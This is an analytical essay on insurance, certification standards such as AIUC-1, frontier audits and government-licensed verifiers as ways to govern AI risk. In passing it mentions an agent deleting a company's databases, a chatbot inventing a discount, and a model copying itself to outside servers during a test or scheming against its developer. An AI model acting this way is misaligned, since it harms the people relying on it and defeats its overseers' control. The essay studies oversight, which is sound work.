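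Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference to test whether private insurance prevents leaks. They followed every facility in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Studies of insurance often fail because careful and careless people choose different policies, but this one avoided that problem because public cover was so cheap that practically every owner took it where it existed, and no owner in Michigan could keep it.

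Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's prices ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997 a station could insure three new fibreglass tanks for $825 to $1,350, depending on the insurer. Two insurers charged $3,800 and $5,610 for three bare steel tanks from 1975, and a third refused to cover them. One insurer charged 10 to 20 percent more if there had been a previous leak.

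| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois (kept its public fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
| Indiana (kept its public fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Leaks declined everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan avoided about 3,200 leaks in eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, that saved around $400 million.

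This calculation assumes that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same number of leaks as its neighbour's. Michigan began with more leaks and older tanks, so its rate had further to fall. If it would have fallen by the same percentage as the rate in Illinois, the switch prevented roughly 2,000 leaks. The same comparison with Indiana gives about 1,600. Even the lowest of these figures is large. Yin and colleagues point out that analysts in Michigan had expected the state to have a worse clean-up problem than others, so leaks there probably would not have fallen faster anyway.

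The study found that about the same proportion of facilities closed in Michigan as in Illinois, so private insurance did not simply drive petrol stations out of business. Roughly half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from facilities that stayed open. Their leak rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100, compared with a fall from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. The rest came from facilities that closed, because those in Michigan had been more prone to leaks than those in Illinois and shut sooner after 1995.

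Private insurance prices gave owners a clear reason to replace old tanks. An owner with three single-walled, 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, while bringing the expense forward would cost perhaps $2,700. An owner with public cover faced the same cost but saved nothing on the fee. The public funds officially required participants to meet federal technical standards, but a federal official told Yin and colleagues that administrators sometimes paid owners who broke the rules. Owners and legislators had come to see payment as an entitlement, and refusing it would have left the pollution in the ground.

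The study's evidence of greater care is partly indirect, because nobody had collected records of what owners spent on maintenance or new equipment. The records also lacked installation dates for 14 percent of Michigan's tanks, 53 percent of Illinois's and 64 percent of Indiana's, so some of the detailed comparisons are less reliable than the overall leak rates. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain the result, because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. They ask other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

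All the owners in the study had cover of some kind. The study therefore compares cover priced by risk with cover at a flat price, and provides little evidence on whether an insured company is more careful than an uninsured one. Private insurers in Michigan also relied heavily on the government, which made cover compulsory, set technical standards, inspected tanks and required owners to report leaks. A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), explains that insurance may still add something to fines and mandates because small firms can escape a fine through bankruptcy and ignore mandates that regulators do not enforce.

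### The directors' insurers

Companies buy insurance for their directors and senior managers, mainly against lawsuits from shareholders. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in this market and reported in 2007 that insurers did not monitor how companies were governed after selling them a policy, even though settlements can be very large. The insurers also did little to control the cost of defending the companies in court. They did examine companies before selling a policy, and they charged more to those that looked risky.

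Part of the explanation is that the managers who choose the policy are also the people it protects, and they have little reason to want an insurer who interferes. The insurer's task is also harder than in Michigan, because an insurer can find out the age of a fuel tank but has no comparable way to measure whether a finance director is tempted to hide a loss. Interviews are good evidence of what insurers did, but they cannot show whether the insurance led to more misconduct.

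### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, because it covers software that changes quickly and that insurers find hard to inspect. Much of its early growth came from a 2002 California law, the first in the United States to require companies to report thefts of personal information. Customers who learned of the thefts sued, and companies bought insurance to pay for the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study in which the average company that suffered a breach spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

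The US government hoped cyber insurance would make computer systems safer. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss what was holding the market back. Officials and companies believed insurers could learn from past claims which protections worked and offer discounts to clients who installed them. They also expected yearly renewals to let insurers keep up with new threats faster than regulators could. Advocates now make almost the same argument for AI insurance.

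The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that it did little to strengthen customers' security. The first obstacle was a lack of data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, which they usually kept quiet about for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Insurers gradually built up records of claims, but these did not always show which safeguards the client had used, sometimes because insurers' lawyers feared that plaintiffs would find the information. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims could be a poor guide to future ones.

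Insurers therefore had trouble deciding what to require. A companion article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), reports that many insurers ask for encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication but often lack good evidence about which of these works best. Without that evidence, they had no firm basis for a common standard.

Cyber insurers also had trouble checking what clients told them about their security. Most relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A technical inspection would have found the gap, but brokers and clients wanted a quick, easy process, and an insurer that insisted on more could lose the sale. Most insurers therefore based the premium on the client's revenue and industry instead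 of its security.

In 2019 and 2020, ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, caused an unexpected surge in claims for cyber insurers. Many doubled or tripled their premiums. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post by a security specialist on the Shostack + Friends Blog, says that cyber insurers repeatedly mispriced their policies, which often drained their reserves.

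Trout argues that cyber insurers have since begun to solve the problem. Some now scan their clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of waiting for an annual form, partly through agreements with the big cloud companies that host the clients' software. Insurers have also agreed on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes impose such requirements, but say many still depend on questionnaires. The newer methods may not have spread far yet.

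It is unclear how much the new requirements improved safety. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication normal in the 2010s. But in the same decade, New York's financial regulator required it at many of the firms it supervises, and large software companies promoted it to their customers. The claim isn't backed by a comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois. If insurers did make multi-factor authentication normal, most of their influence came after the ransomware losses, nearly twenty years after the law that helped start the market.

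The government eventually stopped waiting for insurers to collect data on cyber incidents. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report them, though the law had still not taken effect in late 2025. Schwarcz and Wolff think such reporting could have started twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that the private sector would collect the data.

### Will AI insurance go the same way?

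Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face more severe versions of the same obstacles. Companies have little reason to publicise their AI failures, so the known incidents are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. When a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. There is also less agreement about how to make an AI system safe than about how to secure an ordinary network. Many companies depend on the same few AI models, as they do on a few operating systems and cloud services, so one fault could lead a large share of an insurer's clients to file claims at once.

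Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about insurers concern chatbots, agents and possible catastrophes. For these they want governments to require reports, audits and tests in advance, although they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers. They are less doubtful about some other uses of AI. Crashes of self-driving cars are public and fairly frequent, so insurers may learn to predict them, and some insurers have for years sold guarantees that a narrow AI product will perform as promised.

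An IBM survey suggests at least one place where an insurer could start. It found that 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no proper controls on who could use the system. Such controls are a basic precaution. An insurer can ask for them without a theory of AI safety, but it has to check that they work, which is where cyber insurers went wrong.

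Trout's reply, published while he was working for AIUC, begins by arguing that every new risk lacks a history of losses, and that insurers can produce information about AI by attacking a system themselves. This is true, but it distinguishes AI from cyber risk less sharply than he suggests. Cyber insurers could also have hired people to break into their clients' networks, but they seldom did because thorough tests cost money and annoyed customers.

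A more important difference may be that some AI companies want to be tested. A business that sells voice agents to banks can use a certificate to win contracts, as ElevenLabs did, so it has a reason to let outsiders test its product. A company buying cyber insurance for its own network usually had less to gain from an inspection. This incentive applies to firms that sell AI products to cautious customers, but it is weaker for companies that only use AI internally and for frontier developers whose customers will buy the model with or without an insurer's approval.

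Trout also expects AI risks to involve fewer intelligent opponents. Hackers study defences and look for ways around them, whereas an AI agent that quotes the wrong price is making a mistake. Past mistakes can help an insurer predict future ones if the system stays roughly the same. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this distinction but think AI is changing too fast for it to help much. The distinction helps even less with deliberate misuse, and Trout makes an exception for AI systems that scheme against their developers.

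His evidence from insurers' accounts is less convincing. Cyber insurance is profitable, and its losses as a share of premiums are under control, which he takes to mean that crude measures such as company size work well enough. But an insurer can control its losses by raising prices, lowering coverage limits and excluding the worst events, without making any client more secure. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that crude pricing may keep insurers solvent, but object that it does not reward safety.

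Sharkey and Abraham are more hopeful in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They expect insurance written specifically for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, from a small business to one worth $16.5 billion in the United States alone. They could be right about that even if Schwarcz and Wolff are right about safety. A large insurance market is useful because it compensates many people for their losses, but it doesn't necessarily prevent those losses.

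Both sides want governments to make companies disclose more. Trout says breach notification laws made it harder for companies to hide embarrassing incidents, which led insurers and their clients to put more effort into preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff want similar reporting for AI, partly because the data would help insurers too. The evidence so far favors their pessimism about what insurers will do if governments leave them alone. Cyber insurers improved their methods only after a long time and heavy losses, and nobody has yet shown how much harm the improved methods prevent.

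### What the successful cases share

Insurance seems to have worked best where losses were frequent. Before 1995, about one Michigan facility in fifteen had a leak each year, so insurers could learn which kinds of tank failed and check whether their prices were right. Frequent losses are not enough, though. Cyber insurers had plenty of claims but often did not know which precautions their clients had taken.

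The precautions also have to be easy to measure. A surveyor could see whether a roof had a trap door, and an insurer could look up the age of a tank. These facts change slowly, so an inspection stays valid for months or years. But an AI company may replace its model or give an agent new powers during a policy, and then the insurer has to test the system again.

The third shared feature is an insurer that pays for failures and can act to prevent them. The mill owners' mutuals paid for fires and could refuse to cover a picker room. Michigan's public fund paid for leaks, but it charged every owner the same fee and could pass its losses on to taxpayers until they objected.

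Customer-service agents fit this pattern fairly well. They make frequent mistakes that testers can count, and an insurer can charge more for an agent that makes too many. A frontier developer's decision to release a dangerous model fits it badly, because a disaster would be rare, nobody has an agreed measure of adequate care, and the harm could far exceed what any policy covers. Boiler inspection suggests a partial solution to the problem of rarity, because inspectors could recognize an unsafe boiler by its corrosion before it exploded. An AI insurer could likewise learn from near misses, such as a model getting past its restrictions during a test, but only if the developer has to report them.

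## Private safety standards and audits for AI

An insurer needs a written definition of a safer AI agent before it can charge less for one. AIUC provided such a definition in 2025 with AIUC-1, the standard used for the ElevenLabs certificate. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. AIUC reproduced it in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

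Schellman (2026), a firm that audits companies against the standard, credits more than 60 corporate security leaders, the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance with helping AIUC draft it. The alliance has also suggested which companies should seek the certificate, but its advice is not independent because it helped with the drafting.

Security leaders at large companies know what they want sellers to prove, so a standard they helped to write has a good chance of appearing in purchasing contracts. They have less reason to think about people outside the transaction. Only two of the standard's 51 requirements fall under harm to society, one on the use of AI for cyberattacks and the other on its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

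### From a risk to a requirement

AIUC illustrates its method with an agent that tries to pay a refund without authority. Agents act through tool calls, the commands they send to other software such as a payment system, so AIUC requires companies to restrict unsafe tool calls. The more specific controls under this requirement include limiting the agent to approved functions, capping its transactions and recording every call. AIUC also requires outside experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data.

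AIUC distinguishes controls that a company should have from those it may have, and puts human approval for sensitive actions in the second group. A certified agent may therefore be able to pay refunds without asking anyone, as long as it stays under its cap. That makes sense for small refunds, because there would be little point in automating them if a person had to approve each one. Making approval optional is more worrying for an agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's databases. A confirmation step would probably have stopped that agent. A list of approved functions might have stopped it too, but only if someone had thought to leave deletion off the list.

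AIUC treats invented answers, such as the discount that Air Canada's chatbot made up, in a similar way. Companies should check facts or flag uncertain answers, have outsiders test for invented answers every quarter, and plan for cases in which an invented answer costs customers a lot of money. But the published requirements and controls set no maximum rate of invented answers, though AIUC may apply a limit when it reviews the test results. A customer who wants to know how often the agent failed still has to ask for the test report.

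### What the auditors check

A company first agrees with an auditor which AI agent the audit will cover. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that performs these audits, says that auditors review the code the company actually runs, its configuration and its logs. AIUC also sends the agent thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave. AIUC then reviews both sets of findings and decides whether to issue the certificate. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, estimates in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process takes four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts a year if the tests continue at least every three months.

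Good auditors look for evidence that a company designed a control and that the control works. For example, the company might have a written refund limit and a log of refunds that its software refused. AIUC draws this distinction in its submission and recommends that banks collect both kinds of evidence.

Cyber insurers went wrong by trusting questionnaires, so it matters how much of AIUC-1 a company could satisfy with paperwork. Six of the 51 requirements call for outsiders to test how the agent behaves. These tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks particular to the customer, invented facts and tool calls. For most of the rest, the company shows the auditor its policies, settings or records. Some of that evidence is strong, such as a setting that prevents one customer's data from reaching another. Other evidence is weaker, such as a plan for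 handling a security breach, which shows only that the plan exists.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy requirements on safety and harm to society. His warning is less accurate about safety, because three of the safety requirements call for quarterly tests by outsiders. For the two requirements on harm to society, AIUC accepts a company's documentation of its safeguards.

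Some of the more demanding safety requirements are optional. According to AIUC, companies can choose whether to flag high-risk outputs for human review and whether to let users pause or stop the system. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate but have quite different arrangements for human control, so a buyer who cares about this has to find out which options the seller chose.

### When the agent changes

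AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model, new instructions, new tools or wider permissions should prompt a reassessment of whatever the change affects.

Under AIUC-1, the company makes the first assessment of changes to its AI agent. The company has to list the changes that need approval, make a named person responsible for each, and test the agent before releasing them. AIUC's examples include choosing a different model, removing a safeguard, and any change that moves test results by 10 percent in either direction. A company that relied on the 10 percent threshold could miss a gradual decline. Three successive updates that each lowered test results by 8 percent would each stay under the threshold, but together they would lower the results by 22 percent.

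With quarterly testing, a seller could change its model the day after a test and run the new one for almost three months before anyone independent examined it. Quarterly testing is still far better than the annual form many cyber insurers relied on. An insurer could shorten this delay by requiring clients to report a change of model immediately, as car insurers expect customers to report a new driver.

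The standard also needs updating. AIUC merged four requirements into two in early 2026, issued another release in July, and publishes a record of its changes. Few legislatures could revise a law that often, but frequent revisions can still miss outdated material. The July text still suggests that companies use the 2023 edition of a US government catalogue of attacks on AI, while AIUC's submission that month cites the 2025 edition. The standard mentions the catalogue only as an example, so the outdated reference probably does little harm.

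### What a certificate means

In May 2026, Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, announced that its agents had passed. In the press release (Fieldguide, 2026), AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board to which Dattani contributed, AIUC was more cautious, writing that certification ordinarily indicates that something meets specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety.

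The cautious version is correct, and it matters to the bank that wants to buy a voice agent. The bank will connect the agent to its own customer records, give it instructions and decide what it may do without approval. AIUC itself advised the board that a seller's certificate does not show whether a customer has configured the system properly. The bank has to test its own setup and remains responsible for what happens.

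The certificate may not cover the product the bank is buying. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to submit, with which tools and data. AIUC proposed definitions of an agent and of the wider system around it to the Financial Stability Board, but the requirements it attached contain neither definition. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

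Other frameworks serve different purposes, as the table shows. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US government's standards agency, and SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

| Framework | What it covers | Who checks | Do the checks test the AI's behaviour? |
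|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | An auditor that AIUC accredits, and AIUC itself | Yes, at least every three months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | A certifier that an outside body accredits | Not directly |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advice on managing AI risks | Nobody, since NIST offers no certificate | Only if the company chooses to run tests |
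| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls, such as data security | An accounting firm, under AICPA rules | No |

An ISO 42001 certifier first reviews the management system's documents and design, then examines whether the system works in practice. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certificate is valid for three years. A company could earn it by assigning responsibilities and following its procedures, and still sell an agent that gives bad advice. An agent might also do well in AIUC's tests while the company has no good way of handling the next problem. Zeltser therefore suggests looking for both certificates.

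ISO 42001 auditors have more independent supervision than AIUC-1 auditors. The accounting firm Aprio had to satisfy the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which did not write ISO 42001, that its certification work was competent and impartial (Aprio, 2026). AIUC-1 auditors answer to AIUC, which wrote the standard. AIUC watched Sensiba audit a customer-service company called Cresta before giving Sensiba full accreditation. Watching an audit is a sensible way to judge an auditor, but no outside body checks AIUC in the same way.

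The AICPA may give AIUC some of the authority it lacks. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations announced a joint certification in October 2026, which they describe as the first comprehensive and independent review of business risk from AI systems. It combines the two existing schemes (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Accountants' long experience of auditing under professional rules should help with evidence and record-keeping, but they have less experience of judging whether thousands of hostile prompts tested the right things. In November, Sensiba still described AIUC as the body that accredits the auditors.

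### From certificate to insurance

The companies that have announced certificates mostly sell AI agents to other businesses. Besides ElevenLabs and Fieldguide, they include UiPath, which automates office work and was audited by Schellman, and BlackLine, which sells accounting software. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reports that BlackLine calls itself the first financial operations platform of its kind to earn the certificate. Fieldguide also claims to be the first in its category. These claims suggest that certificates were still fairly rare in late 2026.

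ElevenLabs' insurance shows how an audit can affect cover. AIUC's tests gave insurers a record of how often and in what ways the agents failed. AIUC says the insurers offer AI-specific cover to companies that earn the certificate, which makes the certificate a condition of getting this cover. It is less clear whether a better test result also lowers the premium. Kvist has said it could, but the standard contains no scale for turning results into prices and mentions insurers only as people to call after something has gone wrong.

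AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser considers this his most serious concern. He compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that if it certified agents carelessly, it would lose money insuring them.

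Their reply has a precedent, since Hartford Steam Boiler also inspected the boilers it insured. But the comparison holds only to the extent that AIUC shares in the losses. In the ElevenLabs deal, "leading insurers" offered the cover, so they may have to pay a large part of any claim. If AIUC earned most of its money from certificates and commissions and paid few claims, it would be more like a rating agency than like Hartford.

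Insurers with no stake in AIUC could help to settle the question by comparing losses from certified and uncertified agents. If certified agents caused fewer or smaller losses, insurers would have a reason to charge clients who use them less; otherwise, they could ignore the certificate. The comparison will require some years of claims data. Until then, the best evidence for the certificate is the content of the tests, most of which buyers can see only if the seller shows them.

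If many insurers relied on the same certificate, a weakness that its tests missed could appear in thousands of insured agents at once. AIUC calls this danger "correlated false confidence". Competing standards would reduce this risk, but sellers could then look for the easiest one to pass.

### Auditing frontier developers

The AIUC-1 requirement on weapons shows a limit of auditing AI agents. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model cannot easily find out whether the model could help a person make a biological weapon, so AIUC-1 relies mainly on the model developer's own test results. An auditor can confirm that the company has obtained these results, but cannot check them by auditing the company alone. Every certified agent built on that model therefore depends on the same claim by the developer.

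Audits would have to cover the developer as well as its products, because harm can begin before there is a product to certify. If a model copied itself to outside servers during a test, as in one of Trout's examples, no customer's auditor would have seen the model yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on how outsiders could assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, covers the whole organisation.

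Auditors of a frontier developer would need access to unreleased models. They would also need to know who can copy the files that make up a model, what the company does when a test goes badly, and who has the power to delay a release. Some of this is visible only from inside the company. An auditor with access to the company's records, unlike a customer, could compare test dates with release dates to find out whether the company released a model before testing it.

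*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to have deep, timely and secure access. These aims can conflict. Giving auditors a copy of an unreleased model creates a second place it could be stolen from. Having them work only on the developer's computers lowers that risk, but may let the developer see which tests they run and prepare for them next time.

The paper also proposes AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusion. Accountants already distinguish between a review of a company's accounts, in which they mainly ask questions and look for implausible figures, and a full audit, in which they test the records themselves. Without agreed levels, two AI developers could both advertise an outside audit even if one had done little more than answer a questionnaire.

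In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its new model gives no useful help with biological weapons. The table shows how an auditor's work changes what a reader can conclude from that claim.

| What the auditor does | What the auditor can establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's test report | The reported results support the claim | The developer may have left out bad results |
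| Repeats the developer's tests | The reported results are accurate | The tests may have been too easy |
| Designs new tests and runs them on the unreleased model | The claim survives tests that the developer did not choose | The developer may change the model before release |
| Also inspects records, interviews staff and returns after each major change | The developer's practices match its claims over time | Staff may hide something deliberately |

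Each step costs more and requires the developer to reveal more. A business that wants help with marketing copy may be satisfied with the first, while an insurer asked to cover billions of dollars in damage should want the last. The later steps also suit a technology that changes quickly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk. The developer would probably pay for the work, a conflict of interest that the paper also examines.

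Frontier models have no equivalent of the national boiler code, but auditors can still check whether developers follow their own safety policies. An auditor with full access could establish this beyond reasonable doubt even if the policy is weak, so high assurance does not imply high safety. If auditors check only whether a developer follows its own policy, the developer can make its audit easier to pass by promising less.

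## Private verifiers licensed by governments

Some scholars and legislators want the government to decide how much risk is acceptable and to license private bodies to judge whether frontier developers stay within that limit, rather than have auditors hold developers to safety policies the developers wrote themselves. American bills call these licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

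A legislature or agency first defines the outcome it wants, for example that a new model must not make it much easier to build a biological weapon, and leaves the choice of tests to the verifiers. Private bodies apply for a licence by explaining how they would measure the risk and stay independent of the companies they assess. A developer hires one of the licensed bodies and gives it access to models, records and staff. The verifier reports its findings to the developer and, in stricter versions, also to the government. The agency can withdraw the licence of a verifier that does poor or dishonest work.

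Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this design to policymakers, argues that fixed rules will fall behind the technology, whereas competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. Advocates of insurance say much the same about insurers. But the design relies on the government answering the political question of how much risk the public should bear, and leaving verifiers only the technical question of how much risk a model poses. If the government defines the required outcome loosely, the verifier ends up answering both.

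### Compulsory and voluntary versions

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets for AI. Under Hadfield's idea, as Weil (2026) summarises it in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers must pay for oversight from private regulators, which governments license and hold accountable for safety standards. Developers can choose their regulator, so regulators compete for customers and have a reason to look for cheaper ways of meeting the government's goals.

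Ball (2025) proposed optional oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could ask a government-authorised private body to confirm that the developer meets a "heightened standard of care". In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law covering compensation for injuries and losses. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and Weil reports that Fathom turned his idea into model legislation.

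The protection would cover a developer whose chatbot helped a criminal write fraudulent messages, but not one whose agent damaged someone's property when the user's instructions were proper. Developers would also remain subject to civil-rights and consumer-protection laws.

Ball wants the private bodies to oversee whole companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, so an assessment of one version may soon be out of date. Rules that apply only to models above a certain size can also miss new techniques. According to Ball, many such thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although these were clearly among the most advanced systems. A private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

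Legislators may find a voluntary scheme easier to pass, but the developers that most need scrutiny can stay out of it. Legal protection will attract only developers that fear being sued, and a startup with too few assets to pay damages may not fear that.

The protection may also discourage precautions that the verifier does not require. Suppose a developer could avoid $20 million a year in expected damages by spending $5 million a year to detect fraudsters among its users. It will spend the money if it is liable for the fraud, but if it is certified and its verifier does not require fraud detection, it has no damages to avoid and will probably save the $5 million. Weil objects that such shields replace a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the protection.

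A defender of Ball's scheme could reply that courts may seldom hold developers liable for their users' crimes anyway. Victims would then give up little and might gain from the higher standard of care. But developers who face few successful lawsuits also have little reason to accept oversight in return for protection. The scheme works best where developers fear lawsuits enough to join, which is also where victims give up the most.

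### What legislators have done

By early December 2026 California and Connecticut had enacted voluntary schemes, and Congress had a compulsory one before it.

| Law or bill | Who must undergo assessment | Who picks and pays the verifier | Legal effect | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The company that wants an audit | A court can consider the audit, but it does not settle the case | Signed 9 September 2026; the state must write its rules by 1 January 2028 |
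| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the law concerns auditors | The company that wants an audit | Sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for them | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 (pilot scheme) | Nobody | The company that wants a certificate | The certificate helps the company in court without fully protecting it | Signed in spring 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | The developer | Overrides state laws on developing AI models for three years | Released 4 June 2026 |
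| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer | Overrides state rules on AI audits, risk disclosure and incident reports, with no end date | Introduced 23 July 2026; under revision in late November |

California's SB 813 changed a great deal before it became law. Under an earlier version, certification might have protected developers when someone sued over a certified model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January 2026 version, lists Fathom as the bill's source. Weil wrote in late July that the bill had failed, but the state senate approved an amended version by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it ten days later. Weil's criticism of the liability shield therefore applies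 to the earlier bill.

In the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an AI system's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from the system. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice could cite its audit in court, but the injured person could answer that the audit was out of date or missed the fault, and could still win. A court might well have considered such evidence without the new law, so the extra protection is probably small. The law also does not make a company liable solely for failing to meet one of the standards.

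The law also gives officials little information about AI companies. Each IVO must report each year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but it does not have to report what it found at the companies it assessed. The state's rules for withdrawing an IVO's designation must take account of false statements in audit reports, yet the law gives officials no routine way to see those reports. An IVO could describe sound methods in its annual report and pass every client without officials noticing.

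Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the law takes effect on 1 January, but companies may have to wait until 2028 for the first designated IVO.

Connecticut's scheme is part of a broad AI law. According to Weil, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs during a multi-year pilot. The pilot could test whether verifiers that compete for clients become lenient, if the state records how often each verifier refuses a certificate and what later goes wrong with the products that verifier approves.

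Illinois has gone further in one respect by requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Those audits check whether a developer complies with its safeguards, while an IVO under the federal bill would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

### The FRONTIER Act

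Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Section 112 would have had the director of a federal AI standards centre license and oversee the IVOs (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors then split up the draft because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

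The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It adds two further levels of duty based on a company's finances over the previous three years. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must publish a safety policy and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the policy. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months on whether the policy and the company's practices are adequate. The IVO must consider models used only inside the company, so it could find a problem before any customer has access.

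The requirements apply only to companies that meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore train a very dangerous model without needing an IVO or even a yearly audit. The Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The bill defines protection as adequate when a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, for instance because a model helped someone make a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

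This leaves much to the verifier's judgment. Suppose a model had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 billion. A verifier who expected the model to bring $500 billion in benefits could approve it, while one who expected $50 billion would have to object. Engineers who are good at testing models may not be especially good at forecasting economic benefits. On a literal reading, the bill also allows more risk as models become more useful, even if the people at risk receive few of the benefits. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to narrow the differences between verifiers' judgments.

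An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes a bad result harder to hide. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response is good enough. The developer would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

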